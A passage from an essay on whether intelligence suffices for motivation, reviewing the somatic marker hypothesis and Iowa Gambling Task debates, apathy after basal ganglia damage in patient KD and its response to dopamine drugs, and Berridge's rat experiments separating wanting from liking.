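Markers can also be positive, and they help hold an option in attention while the person thinks about it. Damasio claims that feelings cut a large problem down to a size that reasoning can handle, not that they replace reasoning.

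Without markers, Elliot would have to work out the costs and benefits of every option. He might manage a simple choice, but in a complicated one he would either deliberate endlessly, as with the restaurants, or settle on something other people would have dismissed at once, as with the business partner. Because the hypothesis covers both indecision and rashness, few bad decisions would count against it. Damasio also accepted that markers can do harm. He describes another patient with this kind of damage who drove calmly over an icy road where other drivers had panicked and skidded. The next day, he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment.

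This is a specific version of the view that intelligence and emotion are inseparable, and Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa designed a task to test it.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to win as much as possible by drawing cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The player is told that some decks are worse than others, but not how they differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

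| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 each | Wins $1,000, loses $1,250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | Wins $1,000, loses $1,250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 each | Wins $500, loses $250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | Wins $500, loses $250 |

On average, decks A and B therefore cost the player $25 a card, while C and D earn $25 a card. Someone who lost an average of $25 a card over all 100 cards would lose the whole loan and another $500.

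In the first experiment, which Antoine Bechara and colleagues published in 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved towards C and D. Six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring A and B to the end. EVR played several times and never improved, whereas healthy players did better on a second attempt.

Two years later the same laboratory measured skin conductance, a rough gauge of arousal that rises when a person sweats slightly. Seven patients and twelve healthy people all reacted after winning or losing money. The healthy players also began to react in the seconds before they took a card, and more strongly before a card from A or B. The patients never developed this early reaction, which Damasio's group took to be a trace of the somatic marker, acting as a warning.

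In a third experiment, in 1997, the researchers stopped the game every ten cards and asked players what they knew about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and a clear understanding by around the 80th. According to the researchers, they had started to choose well and to sweat before bad cards even earlier. About 30 per cent of the healthy players never reached a clear understanding and still played normally. Three of the six patients did reach it but kept choosing badly. These three matter more to the question of motivation than the early hunches do, because the object of the game was to make money, and they seem to have known which decks would do that but didn't act on it.

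### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they volunteered. The Iowa researchers had asked players to tell everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave tentative ideas out of their answers to such questions. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students specific questions instead. The students rated each deck, named the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimated its average win, the number of losing cards in ten, and the size of the loss. One can calculate from these estimates what the student should expect to win or lose per card. Someone who thinks that deck B pays $100 and costs $1,250 once in ten cards should expect $100 minus a tenth of $1,250, a loss of $25 a card.

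Most students could identify a good deck from the first round of questions, after 20 cards. A good deck here means one that had paid well in that student's own experience, because decks A and B do look better early on. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice, and the students' answers were more reliable than their play. Maia and McClelland asked another 20 students the original open questions and reproduced the main Iowa results, so the difference seems to come from the questions.

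If players know which decks are good, their skin may react because they know they are about to do something risky. The reaction would then be an effect of their knowledge and needn't guide the choice. Maia and McClelland accepted that unconscious influences might still exist, but claimed that the healthy players' results can be explained without them.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory had never depended on players' ignorance, because it concerns whether an emotional signal is present, and a person can have that signal with or without understanding the game. They also asked why, if knowledge produces the skin reaction, the patients who understood the game showed none before bad cards. Maia and McClelland answered that the injury may have cut the connections from knowledge to both the skin and behaviour.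 That would explain the results, but it means accepting that knowledge needs some further connection before it affects what people do.

The Iowa group also took the finding that students' knowledge was better than their play as further evidence that knowing the right choice doesn't guarantee making it. Maia and McClelland (2005) offered a more ordinary explanation, that a sensible player who is still uncertain will sometimes try a deck that looks worse in order to learn about it. They added that by the 50th card at least 80 per cent of their students knew that the $50 decks were the good ones. By their reading, the 1997 data showed no statistically significant sign of stronger skin reactions to the bad decks before that point.

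Detailed questions may also teach players something they hadn't noticed. The students who answered them didn't play significantly better than the others, which weakens this worry but doesn't remove it. In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having players bet high or low on each choice. When they asked the open questions, their results agreed with the original Iowa finding. But players can bet low out of caution as well as ignorance, so the bets don't show for certain when players know which choices are better.

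### Why the patients lose

The dispute about healthy players leaves the patients' losses unexplained. The Iowa researchers had called the patients' condition "myopia for the future", meaning that the patients take the $100 now and ignore the penalty later. Maia and McClelland pointed out that the game contains no such delay. A card from deck B either carries the $1,250 penalty or doesn't, and the player finds out at once. Someone who cared only about the next card would still do best to take it from C or D.

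Patients with ventromedial damage may do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task because they have trouble changing course. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) reproduces a card-by-card list in which deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before the first penalty. A player learns to like the deck and then has to unlearn the preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by moving some of the penalties towards the beginning and changing nothing else. With the reordered decks, the patients did as well as healthy people. This is hard to reconcile with Damasio's account, because the patients should have lacked somatic markers in that version too.

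Bechara and colleagues answered that changing course requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also noted that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. Maia and McClelland doubted that the signal has to pass through the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also makes it hard to change course.

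In older experiments on simpler tasks, some patients with damage in this region could say that the rules had changed but kept responding in the old way. Both sides accept this gap between what the patients know and what they do, but they disagree about whether a bodily signal normally closes it.

The skin reactions may have reflected how widely a deck's results varied, rather than how bad the deck was. In the original game, the bad decks also had the widest swings between winning and losing. Tomb and colleagues altered the game in 2002 so that the good decks had the widest swings. Players then reacted more strongly before taking cards from the good decks, and chose them anyway. Damasio's group proposed that these reactions were positive markers. But palms sweat in much the same way in hope and in dread, so the player would need some other signal to distinguish the two, and Maia and McClelland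 observed that nobody had found a bodily measure that did so.

### How often a deck loses

Healthy people are less far-sighted in this game than the first studies suggested. Chiu and Lin noticed that half of the penalties in deck C are $50, which cancels the $50 win. Another quarter are $25, which leaves a small profit. Ten cards from C therefore contain an average of 1.25 net losses, compared with five from A. People may choose C mainly because it rarely loses them money, rather than because it is profitable in the long run.

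To find out, Chiu and Lin changed the amounts so that decks A and C each had five clear losses in ten cards, while ten cards from A still lost $250 overall and ten from C still earned $250. Forty-eight students then chose A and C about equally often. They preferred B and D, which lose once in ten cards, although B loses as much overall as A. They did the same when they played the whole game again.

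Other laboratories have also found this preference for deck B. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which healthy people chose B as often as D in 13 of 17 studies. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) reports that the prospect of immediate gains led even Maia and McClelland's well-informed students to make short-sighted choices. The usual score hides the preference for B because it combines B with A and D with C. If people with undamaged brains and normal emotions keep choosing a deck that loses them money over time, their markers can't be guiding them reliably towards long-term profit. The hypothesis could still hold if markers depend more on how often an option has led to losses than on how large those losses were, but it would then explain less of the difference between patients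 and everyone else.

### Where the hypothesis stands

Dunn and colleagues found reasonable support for Damasio's claims about which brain areas are involved, but much less for his claims about the body. They found very little evidence that bodily feedback causes good choices in the game rather than just accompanying them. The as-if loop makes such evidence hard to obtain. If a person with little bodily feedback plays badly, this supports the hypothesis, but if they play well, a defender can say that the brain simulated the feedback. Dunn and colleagues called the theory elegant but thought it needed more support to remain tenable.

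The somatic marker hypothesis hasn't clearly received that support since, though the task has been widely studied. In *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018) counted more than 800 articles on it by 2017. They still listed as open whether the task measures conscious or unconscious learning and whether skin responses can indicate somatic markers. Latibeaudiere and colleagues think conscious understanding may guide players more than the Iowa group first supposed. They present the somatic marker hypothesis as one of two main explanations, and report that a simple rule of staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss predicts choices better than one of the more elaborate models of learning. A harsher 2025 article, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats the hypothesis as a weakened revival of William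 James's theory of emotion and considers the evidence against any important role for bodily responses in emotion rather overwhelming.

Defenders can adopt a weaker position. In *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol distinguish the research on patients, which suggests that emotion matters for practical decisions, from Damasio's proposal about the mechanism. They think markers are more likely to help people notice that they need to make a decision, or act on one they have made, than to help them compare the options. Elliot's trouble getting started in the morning would fit this better than his trouble choosing restaurants.

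Whether the damaged area works through the body matters less than it may seem to the question of what intelligence can do alone. Even if the critics are right that it sends signals straight to the striatum, those signals still give some options more weight than others. They are therefore a form of valuation, and without them a patient can know which deck is better and keep choosing the worse one. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (Verweij, Senior and colleagues, 2015) counts any process that computes the value of a thing as an emotion. On that definition, Damasio's critics also explain choice by emotion. If the critics are right and emotion is defined more narrowly, to include feeling and bodily change, the patients' failure at cards is no longer good evidence that choosing well requires emotion, but it is still fairly good evidence that choosing well requires more than correct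 beliefs about the options.

### Moral judgements without motivation

Some philosophers hold motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. In 2003, Adina Roskies argued that patients like EVR are counterexamples to this view.

Roskies's argument works only if the patients make real moral judgements but lack the motivation that should come with them. To show that they make such judgements, she relied on tests like Saver and Damasio's, in which EVR reasoned about moral dilemmas as well as other people did. EVR was a responsible adult when his tumour appeared, so he had learned moral words in the ordinary way and used them normally for years. That is a reason to doubt the objection a critic might raise, that he only repeats what others call right, as a colour-blind person can learn to say that tomatoes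 are red. As evidence that the motivation is missing, Roskies pointed to the patients' conduct and their lack of normal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. She also anticipated the reply that internalism applies only to people who are practically rational, and objected, much as Pigden does to Foot, that this restriction can make the thesis trivially true.

Michael Cholbi objected in 2006 that the patients may not have the moral beliefs they express. We normally judge what people believe by what they do as well as what they say. If a man says that he ought to keep his promises, but nothing in his behaviour or his body suggests that he is inclined to, this is some evidence that he doesn't believe it. Cholbi's explanation fits the observations, so Roskies needs a reason to prefer her own. She replied that the patients do have moral beliefs. It seems odd that an injury would remove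 a man's belief that stealing is wrong but leave him able to explain why it is wrong, apply the idea to new cases and predict how a thief's victim will feel. Cholbi's objection also creates a problem for internalists. If a lack of motivation always counts decisively against the belief, no patient could ever be a counterexample to internalism, and there was no point in studying patients to test it.

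Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine made a more damaging objection in 2008. The tests ask what a character in a story should do, whereas internalism is about the judgement a person makes in a situation that *I* ought to do this now. A man can reason well about the stories and never reach such a judgement in his own life, because he gets lost among the options or doesn't notice that the moment calls for a decision. He would then fail to act as he should, but not because he made the judgement and was unmoved by it. Nobody had shown that the patients make the first-person judgement and feel no pull from it. Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do suggests that he often didn't reach a judgement.

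The evidence of missing motivation is also weaker than it looks. Skin conductance measures arousal, and motivated people often act without sweating. In the 1990 experiment on which Roskies relied, the patients did not react when they only looked at disturbing pictures, but they did react when the experimenters asked them to describe what they saw. They could still respond, but they needed a prompt. A better test would observe a patient in a real situation, ask what he himself ought to do there, and offer him an easy way to do it. If he repeatedly gave the right answer but did not act, and showed no regret or discomfort, he would be much closer to Martin than EVR was.

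### What the patients still want

These patients plainly have desires and act on them. EVR married again after his first divorce and put his money into a business, and he drove from restaurant to restaurant because he wanted dinner. In the gambling task, patients with similar injuries want the $100, react when they lose and move away from a deck that has just cost them money. These cases are therefore no problem for a Humean, and a rationalist can't cite them as examples of people whom reason moves without desire.

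Elliot may have lost some of his drive. He needed prompting in the mornings, and Eslinger and Damasio wrote of impaired motivation in EVR. But damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can cause a much greater loss of drive, and Elliot did far too much on his own initiative to be described as having no motives. The skin responses of patients like him suggest that he still had some emotion, too. His history is good evidence that a person can list the options, foresee the consequences and still choose badly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a person with intelligence alone could want anything at all.

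## A patient with normal intelligence and almost no motivation

KD was 41 when small strokes damaged his globus pallidus, a part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. He recovered physically within days, but he stopped doing things. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but he remarked that his friends now found him boring. He lost his job and didn't make the effort to claim unemployment benefit. Although he had been a keen enthusiast, he never set up his music system after moving to a new flat, because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

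*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports that KD's verbal and performance IQ were both normal. Depression seems unlikely to explain his behaviour, because he didn't complain of low mood and scored below the depressed range on three rating scales. Three neurologists found no weakness, stiffness or slowness of movement. He gave short answers to their questions and asked none of his own. He knew he had changed but seemed barely concerned. On the parts of a questionnaire that measure initiative and interest, he scored 8 out of 12 for apathy, where anything above 4 is abnormal.

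Masud Husain, the senior author of the paper, described an unnamed patient very like KD in an interview for CortexCast's *Our Brains, Our Selves* (2025). The man was quite happy and saw no problem with having been fired. Friends took him in but soon decided it was a mistake, because he did nothing around the house.

### Two games played with the eyes

Adam and colleagues tested whether the prospect of a reward still affected what KD did. They had him play two games by moving his eyes and compared him with healthy men of about his age.

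In the traffic-light game, KD looked at a red light on a screen. After a second it turned amber, and then, usually between half a second and a second later, green. Once it was green, he had to look as fast as he could at a target off to one side. The prize started at 150 pence and shrank according to this formula, where *t* is the number of milliseconds between the green light and the eye movement:

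Prize in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

Moving 63 milliseconds after the green light earned about 80 pence, and moving 250 milliseconds after it earned about 12. Moving before the green light cost 10 pence.

People need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so nobody can win the large prizes by reacting to the green light. They have to guess when it will come and prepare the movement while the light is still amber. The researchers told everyone to make as much money as possible over 500 trials. Healthy players moved early, meaning before the green light or less than 200 milliseconds after it, on 42 per cent of trials. About half of those movements came too soon and half in time. At those odds guessing is profitable. If a good guess earns 80 pence and a bad one costs 10, the average guess earns 35 pence.

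KD moved early on only 8 per cent of trials. On nearly all the others he waited for the green light and collected a small prize. Healthy players moved early more often as the session went on, but KD didn't.

In the other game, KD looked at a cross for a second and then had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared to its left or right. Only one side paid at a time, and it paid more for faster movements. The paying side switched without warning every 10 to 14 trials. If the money matters to a player, their eyes should move a little sooner towards a target on the paying side. Healthy players took 206 milliseconds on average to start moving their eyes towards a rewarded target and 219 towards an unrewarded one. KD took 235 and 236. His speed was within the normal range, so the strokes had not simply made him slow.

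A difference of 13 milliseconds is small, and its absence in one man would prove little by itself. KD's response to drugs that act on the dopamine system makes the finding more persuasive.

### Levodopa, a break and ropinirole

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that seems to matter more for wanting a reward than for enjoying it. KD first took a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and played both games again an hour later. In the traffic-light game, he moved early on 14 per cent of the first hundred trials and 43 per cent of the last hundred. He made about four well-timed guesses for every false start, so he was not just moving too soon. In the other game, he now started 27 milliseconds sooner towards rewarded targets, and the difference appeared within the first forty trials.

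KD then took levodopa regularly, and after eight weeks his apathy had improved moderately. His doctors thought a drug acting directly on dopamine receptors might work better, so they slowly withdrew the levodopa, left him without medication for four weeks, and then started him on ropinirole.

| Stage | Early movements, traffic-light game | Pence per trial, traffic-light game | Time to start moving: rewarded / unrewarded target |
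|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 8% | 14 | 235 / 236 ms |
| On levodopa (24 weeks; 12 weeks for the times) | 33% | 23 | 206 / 242 ms |
| Four weeks without drugs | Near the level before treatment | 14 | No significant difference |
| On ropinirole | 45% | 27 | 183 / 208 ms |
| Healthy players, first session | 42% | 18 | 206 / 219 ms |

On ropinirole, KD earned as much per trial as the best healthy player. He talked more spontaneously, got on better with people, took more interest in events around him and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 to 4, just inside the normal range.

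In his interview, Husain says levodopa didn't do very much for his patient, and he credits the later drug. When the man came back after a few months, he had a job and a girlfriend, and had smartened himself up. The 2013 paper reports a larger effect of levodopa than Husain remembers, at least on the eye movements.

### Other explanations for KD's recovery

KD never took a placebo for comparison, so he and his doctors had reason to expect an improvement. Expectation could easily affect a questionnaire about apathy, and perhaps a search for work. It is less likely to explain a difference of a few hundredths of a second between the left and right sides of a screen, especially when the side that pays keeps changing.

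Practice is another possible explanation, since KD played these games many times. But six healthy men who played again after an hour, with no drug, guessed about as often as they had at the end of their first session. KD's reaction times are also evidence against practice, which should have made him faster towards both kinds of target. After twelve weeks on levodopa, he was faster towards rewarded targets and slightly slower towards the others. This difference disappeared when he stopped taking the drug, even though he had practised more by then. He was still faster overall than before treatment, so practice probably accounts for some of his speed.

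The weeks without medication are the best evidence that the drugs changed KD's response to reward. They are weaker evidence that the drugs changed his daily life, because Adam and colleagues report his eye movements from those weeks but give no apathy score. If he had gone back to sitting at home and then improved again on ropinirole, it would be much harder to attribute his new job to time or encouragement.

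KD may also have waited for the green light because he disliked the risk of a fine. Adam and colleagues accept this possibility for the traffic-light game, but point out that the other game had no fines. Another possible explanation is that KD had little chance to discover how well guessing paid, since only about 2 per cent of his movements in the first session were well-timed guesses. For both reasons, the game without fines is better evidence that reward had lost its influence on him.

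His case is also unusual. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (Bhatia and Marsden, 1994), a review of earlier reports, found abulia, a severe loss of initiative, in only 10 per cent of patients with damage to the lentiform nuclei, which include the globus pallidus. The figure for the neighbouring caudate nucleus was 28 per cent. Damage in this region therefore doesn't reliably remove a person's drive, and its exact position and extent probably matter a good deal.

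Dopamine drugs help some other people with apathy. In *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues (2017) cite a trial in which apathy fell significantly more in the 19 patients who took a drug of the same type as ropinirole than in the 18 who took a placebo. The evidence is poorer for apathy after a brain injury. In *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020) mention anecdotal reports of benefit and repeat a call for better trials.

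### Patients with nothing on their minds

KD's apathy was severe, but other patients have been even more inert. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who came within seconds of drowning and told his family, "I just didn't want to swim anymore." According to the magazine, the Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane first described such behaviour in 1981. In *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984) described three patients with normal intellectual capacities who did almost nothing on their own but became active when someone stimulated them. Their brain damage was mainly in the globus pallidus. In *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) gave the syndrome the name in their title. Other neurologists call it loss of psychic self-activation, or athymhormia.

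*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village square one morning to rest before she walked home. She was still sitting there after sunset. Another time, she was badly burned on the beach because she didn't move when the shadow of her umbrella shifted.

Before he fell ill, a sixty-year-old university professor started work as early as three in the morning. Small strokes in the caudate nucleus on both sides of his brain left his intellectual functioning high and his memory intact. But he would sit in silence opposite his neurologist until he was asked something, then answer briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking about during these silences, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing, with "no idea, no question, no thought at all".

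A new goal starts with an idea, and this emptiness affects even that. The professor had no plans, whereas a man who had lost only his drive might still have made plans without carrying them out. Thinking is something people do, and apparently it can fail to start, just as walking home from a bench can. A patient like this can still get a normal score on an intelligence test because the psychologist asks the questions. The test measures how well he solves problems set by someone else, not whether he would ever set himself one.

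Not all of these patients lose the ability to form images. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) reports that Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients with auto-activation deficit from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Some of them reported dreams, although their minds were blank by day. At least these patients could still form images, but while awake they lacked whatever starts imagination.

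In some cases, even a direct request fails to produce the right behaviour. Palmisano and colleagues add that patients who have started a task often need further cues to finish it.

### Three kinds of apathy

People can become inactive for quite different reasons. Levy and Dubois (2006), in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, divide apathy into three kinds. KD's music system can illustrate all of them:

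- In **emotional apathy**, a person can't connect feelings, good or bad, with what he is doing or might do. He knows how to set up the system, but the prospect of hearing music has no effect on him.
- In **cognitive apathy**, he can't form or keep track of a plan. He would like some music but can't work out which steps to take or in what order.
- In **auto-activation apathy**, thoughts and actions don't start by themselves. He sets up the system competently if a flatmate tells him to, and otherwise it doesn't occur to him.

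Cognitive apathy is a failure of intelligence, in the sense of planning and solving problems. Anyone who believes that intelligence is enough for motivation can therefore say that an inactive patient has a planning problem that the IQ test missed. KD's case doesn't fully exclude this, because Adam and colleagues report no separate tests of planning. The professor did very badly on a card-sorting test in which people have to infer the rule from feedback, and he hadn't found the first rule after fifty cards. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients with inertia and preserved intellect, and brain scans of seven of them showed reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, which has a large part in planning. The injury may therefore have impaired their thinking somewhat, as people who hold that emotion and intelligence are inseparable would expect.

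But drive can recover while planning stays impaired. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a kitchen aide of 26 whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he came out of his coma, he neither spoke nor did anything unless someone stimulated him, and he said that his mind was completely empty. Levodopa made no difference, even at a dose several times higher than KD's first one. Three years later he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent, but his difficulties with planning and other mental tasks had hardly changed, and he still depended on other people for anything complicated. If poor planning had been the whole cause of his inertia, he should have stayed inert. LD's brain damage was diffuse,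 so his case provides little evidence about which structures matter, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion about planning.

KD's apathy is hard to classify. The site of his strokes suggests auto-activation apathy, which Levy and Dubois associate with damage to the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides. But the strokes mostly hit the region that connects with the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, close to where Elliot's injury was. Levy and Dubois associate damage there with emotional apathy, which also fits KD's indifference to reward. The three kinds may not be as distinct as the scheme implies. A review of research on Parkinson's disease by Del-Monte and colleagues found good support for the cognitive kind, conflicting results on the emotional kind, and a lack of evidence for the auto-activation kind.

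### Emotion, valuation or the link to action

KD may have stopped having emotions about his prospects, stopped giving them any value, or kept valuing them without this affecting what he did. The games he played can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a player whose eyes move no faster for money may not care about the money, or may care without it affecting his eye movements.

*Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 patients who had similar damage and auto-activation deficit with 13 unmedicated patients who had Parkinson's disease. In one task, patients were told how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In another, they could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin responded as strongly to the money, but they didn't adjust their grip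 to the sum on offer. The researchers concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the evaluation of rewards. Strokes don't generally have this effect. In *To engage or not engage*, a group of stroke patients gripped harder for higher rewards, just as healthy people did.

If that conclusion is right, the patients kept some of their emotional response to money, and probably some ability to judge its value, but lost the link from value to action. That link needn't involve a conscious feeling. *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) found that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they can't report how much is at stake.

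This may not apply to every patient. A patient's skin can react to the sight of money even if he doesn't treat the money as a reason to squeeze. Some patients also seem to have lost more than the link. A retired policeman with the same syndrome never asked for food, even after a day without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as those he used to like. If he had still preferred some dishes and just couldn't act on the preference, he should have shown it once the food was in front of him.

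Effort offers another explanation. KD might have valued music and money roughly as before but found that nothing was worth the trouble. Someone in that situation would say he "couldn't be bothered". Adam and colleagues think that dopamine may have helped him partly by making effort less of an obstacle. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* distinguishes two easily confused effects of motivation: directing behaviour towards a goal and determining how vigorously a person acts. In that experiment, activity in a dopamine pathway predicted how hard people squeezed but not how soon they began. KD's game with the left and right targets measured vigour, because he had to look at the target whether it paid or not, whereas his trouble at home was that he didn't begin.

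Dopamine drugs helped KD even though a scan suggested that his main dopamine pathway was intact, so they may have been compensating for damage further along. In *Apathy and impulsivity*, Husain says that apathy and dopamine drugs both affect whether people with Parkinson's disease decide a reward is worth physical effort, but over different ranges of effort and reward. He takes this to mean that other chemical messengers may be involved in apathy.

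### Why KD matters more than Elliot

Elliot had plenty of motives but pursued them badly, whereas KD, who had a normal IQ, did hardly anything without prompting. KD regained his motivation on ropinirole. The drug gave him no new information about unemployment or loneliness, and nobody had argued him into looking for a job. If his intelligence had been enough to make him look for one, it should have done so before he took the drug. The paper gives no IQ score after treatment, so we can't rule out that the drug made him cleverer, but his IQ was already normal before he took it.

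A Humean would predict most of this, but not that KD would sit through hundreds of trials because researchers asked him to. He may have wanted to oblige them, but nobody tested for that, and it would be odd for such a wish to remain when he let his flatmates do all the cooking.

Habit and other people's expectations could account for most of what the professor did, although his own remarks give rationalists some support. He told his neurologist, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm", and said that he ate only on principle. This sounds very much like a man moved by reason after desire has gone. But he called the teaching he continued to do routine, and colleagues and students expected him to turn up. If the thought that he ought to do something could move him by itself, it is strange that he went to board meetings but never spoke first at them.

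A better rationalist reply is that a broken link between value and action would stop reason from leading to action as surely as it stops desire. A paralysed man's stillness doesn't show that he wants nothing. If KD still cared about his music but couldn't get started, his case shows that intelligence isn't enough for acting, but leaves open whether it can make someone care. His lack of concern about his own condition suggests that he had stopped caring, but it isn't conclusive. It would have helped to settle this if a flatmate had set up the music system for him and asked what he wanted to hear.

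## Wanting without liking

Ropinirole could have got KD out of his flat by making music and company more enjoyable. It could also have made him pursue them harder without enjoying them more. In the 1980s most neuroscientists would have preferred the first explanation, because the dominant theory was that dopamine produces pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed it too, until Berridge's experiments on rats changed their minds. If the theory were right, wanting something would largely mean pursuing a feeling, and motivation would need emotion in a fairly strong sense.

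### Measuring wanting and liking in a rat

To measure liking, researchers implant a thin tube in a rat's mouth and run in a little liquid, so that the rat tastes it without having to seek it out. They film the rat's face and count its reactions in the slowed-down footage. A rat sticks out its tongue and may lick its paws after tasting something sweet, and it gapes and shakes its head after something bitter. Human babies and apes make similar faces. To measure wanting, researchers look at how fast the rat approaches something, how hard it works for it and what it puts up with to get it.

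Terry Robinson and Berridge call this kind of wanting incentive salience. A thing has incentive salience for an animal when it catches the animal's attention and draws the animal towards it. Both rewards and the cues for them can have incentive salience, which is why the smell of food can make someone hungry who wasn't a minute earlier. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they think it can occur without conscious desire.

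### A lever that meant salt

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound and a squirt of salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9 per cent sodium chloride, about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever had its own sound and came before a squirt of sugar solution. Nothing followed a third lever. The liquids arrived whether or not the rat touched the lever. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

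After at least fifty pairings of lever and liquid, the researchers injected the rats overnight with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the brain signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats couldn't learn how salt tasted in this new state. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't just made them restless or more interested in levers in general.

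The rats tasted the salt water again only after this. They made about forty times as many facial expressions of liking as on any previous day, but the lever was no more attractive to them than before.

### Why past reward can't explain it

On the usual account of learning from reward, an animal corrects its expectations by its prediction error, which is the difference between what it got and what it expected. In the simplest version:

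New value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that a squirt of salt water counts as −10 and that α is 0.2. The lever's value starts at 0, falls to −2 after one squirt and −3.6 after two, and is very close to −10 after fifty. When the lever first appears in the test, the rat has had no new outcome, so the value is still about −10 and the rat should back away. If the lever then appears several times with no liquid, which counts as 0, its value can rise towards 0 but never above it, so the rat should at most become indifferent to the lever.

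Five days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the lever no longer attracted them, and they partly returned to avoiding it. Their last taste of such strong salt water had been pleasant, so they should have kept approaching the lever if its value depended on that experience.

Mike Robinson and Berridge explain both changes with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). If we leave out rewards further in the future, a cue's pull is its learned value plus log κ, where κ represents the animal's present bodily state. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull stays at the learned value of −10. If a lack of salt raises log κ to 15, the pull immediately becomes +5, with no new learning. The formula describes the reversal well, but it doesn't explain why the change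 applied to the salt lever and not the sugar lever. To explain that, one has to add that κ depends on which need the cue is relevant to.

The rats had to remember which lever went with a salty taste to be drawn to it, and their new need then gave that memory a different value. But this was not much like reasoning about means and ends, since gnawing the lever had never produced salt. In some earlier experiments, rats with a new salt appetite failed to repeat an action that used to bring them salt until they had tasted salt in that state. Other studies did find an immediate increase in pressing a lever paired with salt, so the evidence is mixed. Mike Robinson and Berridge suspect that the rats need a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive.

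The experiment rules out past pleasure from salt as the reason the rats wanted the lever, but they may have been enjoying the prospect of salt. Over 80 per cent of them made liking faces towards the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted anything. Separating wanting from present liking requires changing one without the other, and experiments on dopamine have come closest to doing this.

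### Rats and mice with too little dopamine, or too much

In the work that changed Berridge's mind, he and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of the rat brain that include the striatum. The rats never ate or drank on their own and pursued no other reward, but they still made the normal liking faces when the researchers ran sugar solution into their mouths. Their reactions could also change. The rats learned to gape at a sweet taste after training made it aversive, and a drug that doesn't act on dopamine could increase their liking for another sweet taste.

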